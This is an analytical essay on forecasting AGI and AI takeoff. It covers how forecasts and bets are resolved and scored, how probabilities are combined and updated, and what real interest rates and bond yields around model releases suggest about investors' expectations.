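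The AI Futures dates, by contrast, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at 60% on that assumption, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027, should put the overall chance at 42%.

Some of the disagreement is due to timing. Respondents to the surveys in the first table did not have METR's report when they answered. As recently as August, Lifland's range for an automated coder included 2050. Nobody knows how much the panel's answers would change if it were surveyed again, but comparing its spring answers with the project's November ones overstates the disagreement.

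The groups also attract different people. Those who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a project that studies it full time, and many academic researchers work on topics that give them little reason to think about when AGI might arrive. The AI Futures Project says most experts don't seem to have thought much about that question. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer. None of these groups is a neutral sample, and the survey answers on mathematics show that a larger group isn't necessarily more accurate.

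The November forecasters drew on some of the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they had worked independently. METR's report was the biggest influence on the AI Futures Project's new dates, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as another response to it. Kokotajlo's August inputs also drew on Anthropic's staff surveys and on the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. If METR overestimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, most of these forecasts would be too early for the same reason. Naam's figures are useful partly because they come from other companies, OpenAI and Google, and they support later dates.

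## Putting probabilities on claims that cannot be resolved exactly

Forecasters can score a forecast of AGI only if people later agree on whether AGI arrived. They therefore write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast came true. The prediction that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 was easy to check, and the review *2025 in AI predictions* marked it false. The review rated Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" that year as mostly false, but acknowledged that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to evaluate.

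IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people who define AGI as AI that matches humans at most tasks can still disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard. The speed of a takeoff is even harder to settle because it depends on both when AI reached human level and when it got far beyond that level. Two people who agree on every test result could put the first date years apart.

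### One model, two scores

In September 2026 people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, even though they were looking at the same results from ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and goals themselves. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores from the same day for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

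The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models, and it requires the model to write down anything it will need later. The other harness used OpenAI features that carry the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", compared with 35.2% on the standard harness.

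A question such as "Will an AI score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?" would therefore resolve as yes or no depending on a detail its author might never have considered. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the lower figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large rise.

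The Next Web reports that OpenAI declared the start of an AGI era based on the 99.9% score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games in the test have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world. Choosing one harness in advance would have settled which score counted, but people could still have disagreed about whether Astra is AGI.

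### Fixed tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, each with four tests. A single system has to pass all four.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask deliberately difficult questions |
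| Knowledge and reasoning | Score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Do well on a question-and-answer test covering many subjects |
| Mathematics or coding | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve programming problems from the APPS benchmark |
| Games or physical work | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

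Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder question onto a site where people bet with play money.

These rules are precise, but they can miss what people care about. In February, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a claim by the business professor Ethan Mollick that AI had passed three of the four easier tests, leaving only the Atari game. But three different models had passed them, and the question requires a single model to pass all four. Outsiders also can't easily check how many SAT exams a company used in training. And AI companies have little reason to spend time testing their models on an old Atari game, so the question could stay open long after a model could have passed.

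A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. A person who does well in a two-hour conversation, an exam and a programming test can probably learn an ordinary job, but an AI that does equally well may have trained on thousands of similar problems and still be unable to manage a project. The harder question can also produce the opposite error, because an AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would fail the model-car test. Metaculus's median of October 2032 could therefore be much too late for the milestone that matters to an investor in software companies.

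Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the market's creator not considering the system that passes Metaculus's tests to be AGI. That figure is weak evidence because the market had only a handful of traders. Resolving the market by its creator's opinion also brings back the vagueness that the tests were supposed to remove.

### Votes by experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's question resolves as yes if more than half of its panel agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The professional's standard is fixed at its 2025 level, so it won't rise as people get better at using AI.

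The panel's opinion can still drift, because its members will change over several decades and people may become stricter about the word "AGI" as they get used to what AI can do. A forecast for 2050 is therefore partly a forecast of how people will use the word then.

Predicting a vote can also give a very different number from predicting the event. In another question the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, and its report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why that was wrong. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would vote "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really was rapid, and with 20% probability if it wasn't.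 Her forecast for the vote should be

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

The institute corrected its wording, but some panellists had probably misread the question too, so it's unclear what the 23% measures. The choice of scenarios caused another problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) argues that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, so anyone who expected less progress had no suitable answer.

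### Economic thresholds

Christiano's output-doubling test avoids arguments about what counts as intelligence. Its main weakness is that the data arrive late. Statistical offices publish a year's output after the year has ended and then revise it, so they could confirm a one-year doubling only after the economy had already doubled.

Official figures may also miss some of what AI produces, such as free services. The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, tried to allow for this in a bet that runs to the end of 2044. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. One way for Karnofsky to win $5,000 is for real gross world product to reach at least four times a stated baseline "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan, who would have to pay, decides whether that is plausible, so the bet relies on his honesty.

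Employment is an imperfect substitute for output when judging forecasts about AI. After Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a reader offered to bet that employment in those jobs would not collapse by then. Others replied that firms take years to adopt new technology and that an ordinary recession could also cut employment. One suggested watching for unemployment and productivity rising together, which would be a better sign of AI replacing workers than unemployment alone.

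A threshold can also be set far from the event it is meant to capture. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as at least two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. Both AI companies' revenues are now many times these amounts, so AI share prices could halve, which most investors would call a crash, without revenues falling close to these thresholds.

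### Private bets

A bet forces both sides to write down what would prove them wrong. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

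These stakes are fair only if AI has a 91% chance of succeeding (20,000 / 22,000). Brundage accepted them to show how confident he was. In January 2025 a few dozen forecasters gave him a 17% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Readers can infer very little from the odds about what Marcus believes, since anyone who put AI's chances below 91% would have been happy to take his side.

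Another problem with bets on a takeoff is that money may matter less to the winner. Suppose someone gives a takeoff a 25% chance. Odds of 3 to 1 look fair, because a 25% chance of winning $3,000 balances a 75% chance of losing $1,000. But if she expects a dollar to be worth half as much to her after a takeoff, she needs 6 to 1. Refusing a bet at 3 to 1 therefore doesn't show that she was insincere about the 25%. Someone who expects to lose his job in a takeoff might instead value the winnings more and accept lower odds.

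People can bet on the end of the world by having the optimist pay first and the pessimist repay a larger sum if the world survives, as Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. Under the terms in Econlib (2017), Caplan wins if any humans who have not been uploaded to computers are still alive on the Earth's surface, and a third party both men accept settles other ambiguities.

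For the pessimist, this bet is a loan. If he receives $10,000 now and has to repay $20,000 in four years, he is paying about 19% interest a year. If he borrowed at 10% instead, he would repay only $14,641, and neither debt would matter if the world ended. He should therefore prefer the ordinary loan however certain he is of disaster. Readers of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, about a similar bet running to the end of 2027, asked Colbourn why he didn't just borrow the money. He said he could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at a rate of about 10% that might rise. The terms someone accepts in these bets may therefore depend as much on their access to credit as on their beliefs.

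### Several narrow questions instead of a vague one

Because every rule can fail, forecasters often replace one large question with several small ones. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one, so she expected it to do about five of the ten.

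She scored them in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Two results were unclear. AI seemed to have every skill needed to plan a child's birthday party, but she found no example of it doing so. It had also proved new mathematical results, but perhaps could not have written publishable papers about them. She still learned that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, which she could not have learned from a single question about AGI.

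Cotra warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so narrow questions can have the same bias as benchmarks. Including some tasks that human judges grade would reduce this bias but lead to more arguments about the results.

Small differences in wording still matter. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of those problems. The panel's wording covers a joint proof. If the question had asked whether AI would solve the problem alone, the answer would depend on how much Alpoge contributed.

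Narrow questions can also locate a disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The experts' median was 2030, about 20 years before their median for AGI. Most of their caution about AGI therefore concerns what happens after AI can do a day's programming reliably. Evidence about other occupations is more likely to change their minds than another good programming result, which they would largely expect already.

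### Averages and ranges

Suppose an analyst gives AI a 70% chance of meeting an easy definition of AGI by 2030, a 35% chance of meeting a moderate one and a 10% chance of meeting a demanding one. The average, 38%, isn't her probability for any of the three. It would be the right answer only if someone were going to pick one of the definitions at random to settle the question.

If any AI that meets a harder definition also meets the easier ones, her three figures contain much more information than their average:

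| Outcome by 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI meets none of the definitions | 30% |
| Only the easy one | 35% |
| The easy and moderate ones | 25% |
| All three | 10% |

An investor can ask what each of these outcomes would do to a company's profits. The average gives no way to do that.

Averaging several people's forecasts is more reasonable, provided they all used the same definition. A range is often better still, but readers need to know what it covers. "10% to 70%" could mean that the definitions differ, that the forecasters disagree, or that one forecaster is unsure how to read the evidence. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. More evidence may reduce both, but choosing one definition removes only the part of a range that came from mixing definitions.

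Ranges of dates can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. The institute's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the chances fall to about 20% and 60%.

### Updating on new evidence

An analyst should adjust a probability according to how much more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose she gives a takeoff a 20% chance, then sees a result that is twice as likely if a takeoff is coming as if it is not. Her odds were 1 to 4, and doubling them gives 2 to 4, or a probability of about 33%.

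Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 possible worlds, 20 are heading for a takeoff. If the result appears in 60% of those and 30% of the other 80, it appears in 12 takeoff worlds and 24 others. The probability of a takeoff given the result is therefore 12 out of 36, or 33%.

The hard part is estimating how much more likely a result is if a takeoff is coming than if progress is steady. An impressive benchmark score may be very likely before a takeoff, but it should hardly change anyone's mind if steady progress would have produced it too. Forecasters can guard against wishful thinking by writing down how likely they think a result is under each view before they see it.

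### Multiplying steps

Suppose a claim needs three steps to happen, and someone gives them probabilities of 50%, 50% and 40%. The product, 10%, is the probability that all three happen only if the 50% for the second step assumes that the first has happened, and the 40% for the third assumes that the first two have.

If the figures instead describe each step on its own, the chance of all three could be anywhere from 0%, if the steps tended to exclude one another, to 40%, if the third step happened only in worlds where the first two did. Steps in a takeoff probably make one another more likely, since AI good enough to automate research is also more likely to be good at other work. Multiplying separate estimates will therefore usually give too low an answer.

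The 10% also covers only one route to the outcome. If the outcome would still have a 10% chance of happening another way when the chain fails, its total probability is 19% (10% plus 10% of the remaining 90%).

Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI. One reader multiplied these to get a 1 in 16 chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs by 2030, but another doubted that the odds could be multiplied. The second probability may depend on when AGI arrives, because an early AGI might spread unusually slowly if nobody had prepared for it, or unusually fast if it arrived during a boom. The 1 in 16 also leaves out the chance that AGI arrives in 2028 and takes over half of those jobs within two years.

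### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. People can agree on it even if they disagree about how likely the other event is. They can also use it to check that their own probabilities are consistent. Suppose an analyst sees a 30% chance that METR will report faster acceleration next year, and puts the probability of a takeoff at 50% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. His overall probability of a takeoff should then be 22% (0.3 × 50% plus 0.7 × 10%). If he has been telling people 40%, at least one of his numbers is wrong.

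Prediction markets rarely offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund everyone if the condition is never met. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. It also reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier.

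A conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. In this invented example of 100 possible futures, governments are much more likely to slow AI down when progress looks alarming.

| | Takeoffs where governments slow AI down | Takeoffs where they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming progress | 16 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Calm progress | 0 of 5 | 5 of 45 |
| All futures | 16 of 45 (36%) | 11 of 55 (20%) |

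A slowdown makes a takeoff less likely in both rows. Yet overall, takeoffs are more common in futures with a slowdown, because most slowdowns happen when a takeoff is already close. An investor who saw only the overall figures in the bottom row might wrongly conclude that regulation speeds up AI.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by adding more conditions, such as how fast AI was improving beforehand. The institute is testing whether AI forecasters can separate cause from coincidence in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again, which nobody can do with the world economy.

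### Scoring without an outcome

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. Forecasts of AGI can't be scored this way if nobody can agree whether it has arrived.

One solution is to score people on how well they predict what other forecasters will say later. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the panel's vote for this reason. The institute's Ezra Karger, in an exchange with titotal, gave the example of Bob, who will call AI progress "rapid" whatever happens but can still score well by predicting his colleagues' answers. titotal replied that one number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who says 50% may think that progress is equally likely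 to be rapid or not, or that the panel will answer at random. He recommends also asking for the person's own probability, even though nobody can score it.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule, though few people will work this out in the middle of a long survey. Suppose titotal's expert now expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The institute scored forecasts by squared error, so her best forecast of the panel's share is the average, 36%. If it had used the absolute size of the error, her best forecast would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

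In another method, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Those whose answer is more common than the group predicted get a bonus. For example, if 40% say that AGI has arrived but the group predicted only 25%, those who said yes get the bonus. Under certain assumptions, this makes honesty the best strategy, but everyone in the group can answer honestly and still be wrong.

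Forecasters can also check each other's probabilities for consistency. The probability of AGI by 2028 can't be higher than the probability by 2030, and a demanding definition can't be more likely to be met by a given date than an easier one that it includes. If a forecaster's probabilities break either rule, at least one of them is wrong, but consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate.

Related questions that do resolve give the most useful evidence, but fewer of them are independent than it seems. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* warns that treating related questions as independent exaggerates how much the results show. A forecaster who correctly predicted high scores on ten mathematics tests may have been right about only one thing. Likewise, according to Astral Codex Ten, some experts see forecasters' recent misses, including the 5% chance they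 gave AI of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, as one large error about the pace of AI.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When a forecaster changes her mind because of a report, her new forecast isn't independent evidence that the report is right. METR's November findings about Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Suppose an analyst starts at 20% and decides that METR's report doubles the odds of a takeoff, which takes her to 33%. If she then reads two forecasters who moved their dates because of the report, and doubles the odds again for each, she reaches 67% by counting the same evidence three times.

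The forecasters may still have something to add. If one of them moved from 20% to 50%, he multiplied his odds by four, so he gives the report twice as much weight as she does. He might have good reasons for this, or he might know something else about Anthropic. She should update on either, but ignore the part of his forecast that only repeats METR's result.

To find that part, she can compare what he said before and after the report and check what else changed in between. It also helps to list original observations, such as METR's acceleration estimate and OpenAI's success rates on real tasks, and to record under each one the forecasts and news stories that rely on it, so that ten articles about METR's estimate count as one entry. She should treat share prices the same way, because investors read the report too.

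## What market prices imply

Investors lose money if they are wrong about a takeoff, so they have reason to care about forecasts of one. Economists who try to infer investors' beliefs from asset prices mostly study real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after expected inflation. In late November 2026 the US government was paying a real rate of about 2.8% on ten-year debt. That is high by recent standards, but far too low to suggest that most investors expect AI to make the economy grow several times as fast within the decade. However, economists disagree about whether a takeoff would raise interest rates at all.

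### Why a takeoff should raise interest rates

The main argument, from *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), is that interest rates should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and may want to borrow against that future income, while those who expect to be dead have even less reason to save. But people can't all borrow at once, so in both cases rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to lend.

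In its simplest form, the argument gives a formula:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × g + δ

Here ρ is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting a year even if nothing else changes. g is expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With growth of 3% a year, a dollar next year is then worth about 3% less than a dollar today, so lenders want 3% more.

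Economists usually put γ between 0.5 and 5. If γ is 1 and impatience is 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which is how Chow and colleagues define a good outcome from transformative AI, gives a real rate of 31%.

### A ten-year example

Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1, and people expect growth of 1.5% a year. The real rate is 2.5%, so a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in ten years costs about 78 cents today. (Rates in this example compound continuously.)

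Suppose people now see a 25% chance that growth will instead average 15% a year over the ten years. In that case they would end up about four and a half times as rich, and a dollar then would be worth only 20 cents to them today. The bond's price is the weighted average of 78 cents and 20 cents, or about 63 cents, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 4.5%. If the 25% chance is of extinction, the bond is worth nothing in that case, so its price falls to 58 cents and the rate rises to about 5.4%.

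| What people expect over the next ten years | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Normal growth of 1.5% a year | 2.5% |
| 25% chance of 15% growth, otherwise normal | About 4.5% |
| 25% chance of extinction, otherwise normal | About 5.4% |
| 25% chance of each, otherwise normal | About 8.2% |

Putting average expected growth (4.9%) into the formula would give 5.9% for the second row, which is too high because the formula treats growth as certain. When growth is uncertain, people value the bond mainly for what it pays if the boom never comes, since that is when they will need the money.

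A 25% chance of a boom could not push the ten-year rate above 5.4%, however rich the boom made people, because the bond would keep its full value in the other 75% of cases. Rates therefore depend more on how likely a takeoff is than on how extreme it would be. The same probability also raises rates less when it is spread over a longer period. A 25% chance of extinction at some point in the next 30 years would add only about one percentage point to the 30-year rate.

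### Whether growth has raised rates before

Earlier studies often found little connection between growth and real interest rates, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to measurement problems. Most of those studies took the yields on ordinary bonds and subtracted expected inflation, which they estimated from past inflation. Such estimates can be badly wrong when inflation is changing quickly. Chow and colleagues also warn that short-term rates can mislead, because a central bank that raises rates to fight inflation slows the economy. High rates can therefore precede a few years of low growth, even if high expected growth raises rates in the long run.

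They instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But even the oldest data, from Britain, begin only in 1985, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily and provide few independent observations.

Their broader evidence comes from professional forecasters' ten-year predictions for 89 countries over about 30 years. To estimate real rates, they subtracted expected inflation and an allowance for the risk of government default from each country's ten-year interest rate. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and rose when those expectations rose. The main analysis left out the largest jumps in either measure, but including them did not change the direction of the results.

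This is reasonable evidence that growth expectations affect long-term rates. But growth differed by a few percentage points at most, so applying the result to growth of 15% or 30% relies on the theory. No data could directly test the half of the argument about extinction.

### What bonds do when companies release new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that bond yields fall when a company releases an impressive AI model. A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures. If investors thought better AI would make everyone richer, real yields should rise after these releases.

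The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked Treasuries (TIPS) fell too. The falls began two to three weeks before the release, possibly because outside experts often get early access to the models.

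Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system moved earlier or later. The date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, and yields fell clearly. It moved later around the time of the other 13, and yields changed little. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares did not respond consistently in either group.

Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi ran the same analysis on thousands of sets of random dates. For the 17 good-news releases, random dates produced changes as large as the real ones less than 1% of the time within three weeks either side of a release, and 4% of the time within six weeks either side. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time, gave weaker results. Removing two or three releases left the direction unchanged but could make the result statistically insignificant. But they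 had already reported falling yields in an earlier version covering only 2023 and 2024, and the releases they added from 2025 show a similar pattern.

In the simplest economic model, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. They think investors take transformative AI seriously, but that the data can't show whether investors expect it to raise or lower growth.

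Basil Halperin, one of the three economists who made the interest-rate argument, interprets the falls in yields differently. He told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that they "would suggest that the market on average has been disappointed". That is hard to reconcile with yields falling most around the releases that made forecasters more optimistic about AI progress, unless investors had expected even more.

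### Real yields in late 2026

*US-Anleihen* (2026) gives the yields on TIPS for 23 November. The last column of the table shows roughly what investors were earning for each later period, based on those yields.

| Maturity | Real yield | Implied real rate for the later years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.58% | |
| 10 years | 2.78% | 3.0% for years 6 to 10 |
| 30 years | 3.19% | 3.4% for years 11 to 30 |

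If investors were certain that AI would produce 15% annual growth from the early 2030s, the rate for years 6 to 10 would be near 16% under the assumptions in the ten-year example. Even a 35% chance of such growth over the next decade would put the ten-year rate at about 5.5%. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of full white-collar automation before 2028 at 35% or more if there is no deliberate slowdown. Most bond investors either think such automation is much less likely or doubt it would affect growth that much.

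But the ten-year real yield has risen about one percentage point in the past year, and the Treasury's auction of ten-year TIPS on 19 November had the highest yield since 2002. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra point of growth should add about a point to real rates. One could therefore interpret the past year's rise as a sign that investors expect AI to add a point to growth.

Most analysts have more ordinary explanations for the rise in yields. The ten-year yield before subtracting inflation was under 4% in late February, when war with Iran began to disrupt oil and gas supplies, and *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026) puts it at about 5% on 4 December. Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026) lists stubborn inflation, expected interest-rate increases by the Federal Reserve, heavy government borrowing and investors' worries about the deficit as causes.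 *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the increase between February and September came from higher real yields rather than higher expected inflation.

AI also affects yields through borrowing. According to National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026), many investors and analysts think AI companies are selling so much debt that the market is struggling to absorb it. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* gives the same explanation. This borrowing pushes up rates whether or not bond buyers believe in a takeoff. It shows that the borrowers expect AI to be profitable, which is a much weaker claim than that a takeoff is coming.

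The days after METR published its report on Anthropic show how hard it is to separate these causes. A second *US-Anleihen* (2026) report says that the ten-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% between 9 and 13 November, while expected inflation hardly changed. The rise could be read as a reaction to METR's report, but October's inflation figures had also come in higher than expected, and traders were betting on a stricter Federal Reserve.

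TIPS yields are an imperfect measure of real interest rates. The gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields at the November auction implied inflation of only 2.15% a year over the next decade, which David Enna, who writes about TIPS, called highly unlikely as a forecast. If investors expected 2.5%, the ten-year real rate was about a third of a percentage point lower than the TIPS yield at the auction.

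Small errors like this matter when turning a yield into a probability. On the example's assumptions, a ten-year real rate of 2.78% implies a chance of a little under 4% that growth will average 15%. If people's impatience is 0.5% a year instead of 1%, the same rate implies a chance of about 10%. Nobody can measure impatience that precisely, so real yields can help rule out a widespread belief in an imminent boom but can't give a reliable probability that one will happen.

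### Why rates might stay low anyway

Several objections accept that investors are paying attention but deny that a takeoff would raise real interest rates.

First, AI makes the future more uncertain, and people who feel less secure save more. Suppose the people in the ten-year example see a 25% chance that AI will leave them with half the consumption they would otherwise have had, perhaps by taking their jobs. If that happened, a dollar would be worth twice as much to them, so they would be eager to own safe assets. The real rate would fall from 2.5% to about 0.3%.

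This becomes more important if the gains from AI go to a few people. Average consumption could rise enormously while most households got poorer, and those households' saving could set the price of safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return investors earn on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Longer-term yields fall slightly.

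AI could also lower interest rates without making anyone poorer if its gains go mostly to rich households. These households save a larger share of their income, so they would have more money to put into safe assets. The economist Ricardo Caballero has modelled an AI boom of this kind.

Both explanations fit the falls around model releases better than the simple formula does. Further evidence for them comes from Daniel Björkegren, whose work Andrews and Farboodi cite. He found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One possible reason is that investors expect those models to spread the gains more widely.

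Yields could also have fallen because the risk of a US government default seemed lower. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, so good news about AI could make the government more likely to repay its debts, and lenders would accept less interest. If this were the main cause, the price of insurance against a US default should also have fallen around releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in that price.

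The effect of growth on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues discuss a related case where AI creates products that nobody can buy today. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2036 might save heavily for it, even if she expects to be much richer by then. In that case growth would not raise rates, but a fear of extinction still would. The same is true if people care only about how much they have compared with others.

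These objections make it hard to use yields to track beliefs about AI. If rising yields can mean investors expect a boom, and falling yields can mean they expect a boom with unequal gains, a move in either direction can seem to confirm a takeoff. An analyst who gives the two explanations roughly equal weight should hardly change her mind when yields respond to the next major release.

### Whether investors could be wrong

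When Chow and colleagues first published their argument in January 2023, they interpreted low long-term real rates as a sign either that transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years or that financial markets were badly underestimating it.

Markets usually correct mistakes because people who spot them can make money. Suppose a fund manager is convinced that a takeoff is coming and bets against ten-year inflation-linked bonds. If other investors come to agree and the real yield rises from 2.8% to 4.5%, a bond that makes a single payment after ten years will lose about 16% of its value, and she will profit. But if the rise takes three years, her clients may withdraw their money first. Yields could also fall before they rise, as happened in early November, when a drop in technology and AI shares sent nervous investors into Treasuries.

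The incentive to trade on a forecast of extinction is even weaker, because nobody would be alive to collect if it came true. Someone who expects extinction can gain only by acting beforehand. They can sell their position to people who have come to share their view, or borrow money and spend it, though most people can't borrow at a rate close to the government's. Some people who fear a catastrophe might even save more, hoping to survive it.

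Chow and colleagues point out that rates would rise even if households ignored the future completely, as long as financial markets foresaw the change. But if professional investors mostly care about the next year or two, long-term yields might not reflect it.

Bond investors' expectations also seem to match what most people think. Roytburg describes a survey that Halperin helped run, in which most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. By Halperin's rule, that extra growth would raise real rates by half a point, which would be easy to miss when real rates can move by a quarter of a point in a week. If investors share this common view, low rates are not independent evidence for it.

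Low rates should still somewhat lower an analyst's estimate of the chance of a rapid takeoff. Suppose she gives a takeoff within ten years a 30% chance. She thinks there is a 95% chance that rates would look ordinary now if no takeoff is coming, and a 60% chance if one is, because investors might not have noticed or the gains might be unequal. Seeing ordinary rates should reduce her estimate from 30% to about 21%. If she thinks investors would almost certainly have noticed and driven rates up, her estimate should fall much further.

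### Why shares are a poorer signal

Share prices get far more attention than real yields, but they mix beliefs about AI with several other things. A takeoff would raise future profits, but it would also raise the interest rate investors use to value them. Take the simplest case, in which profits grow as fast as the economy for ever. The value of a share is then

share price = yearly payout / (interest rate − growth rate)

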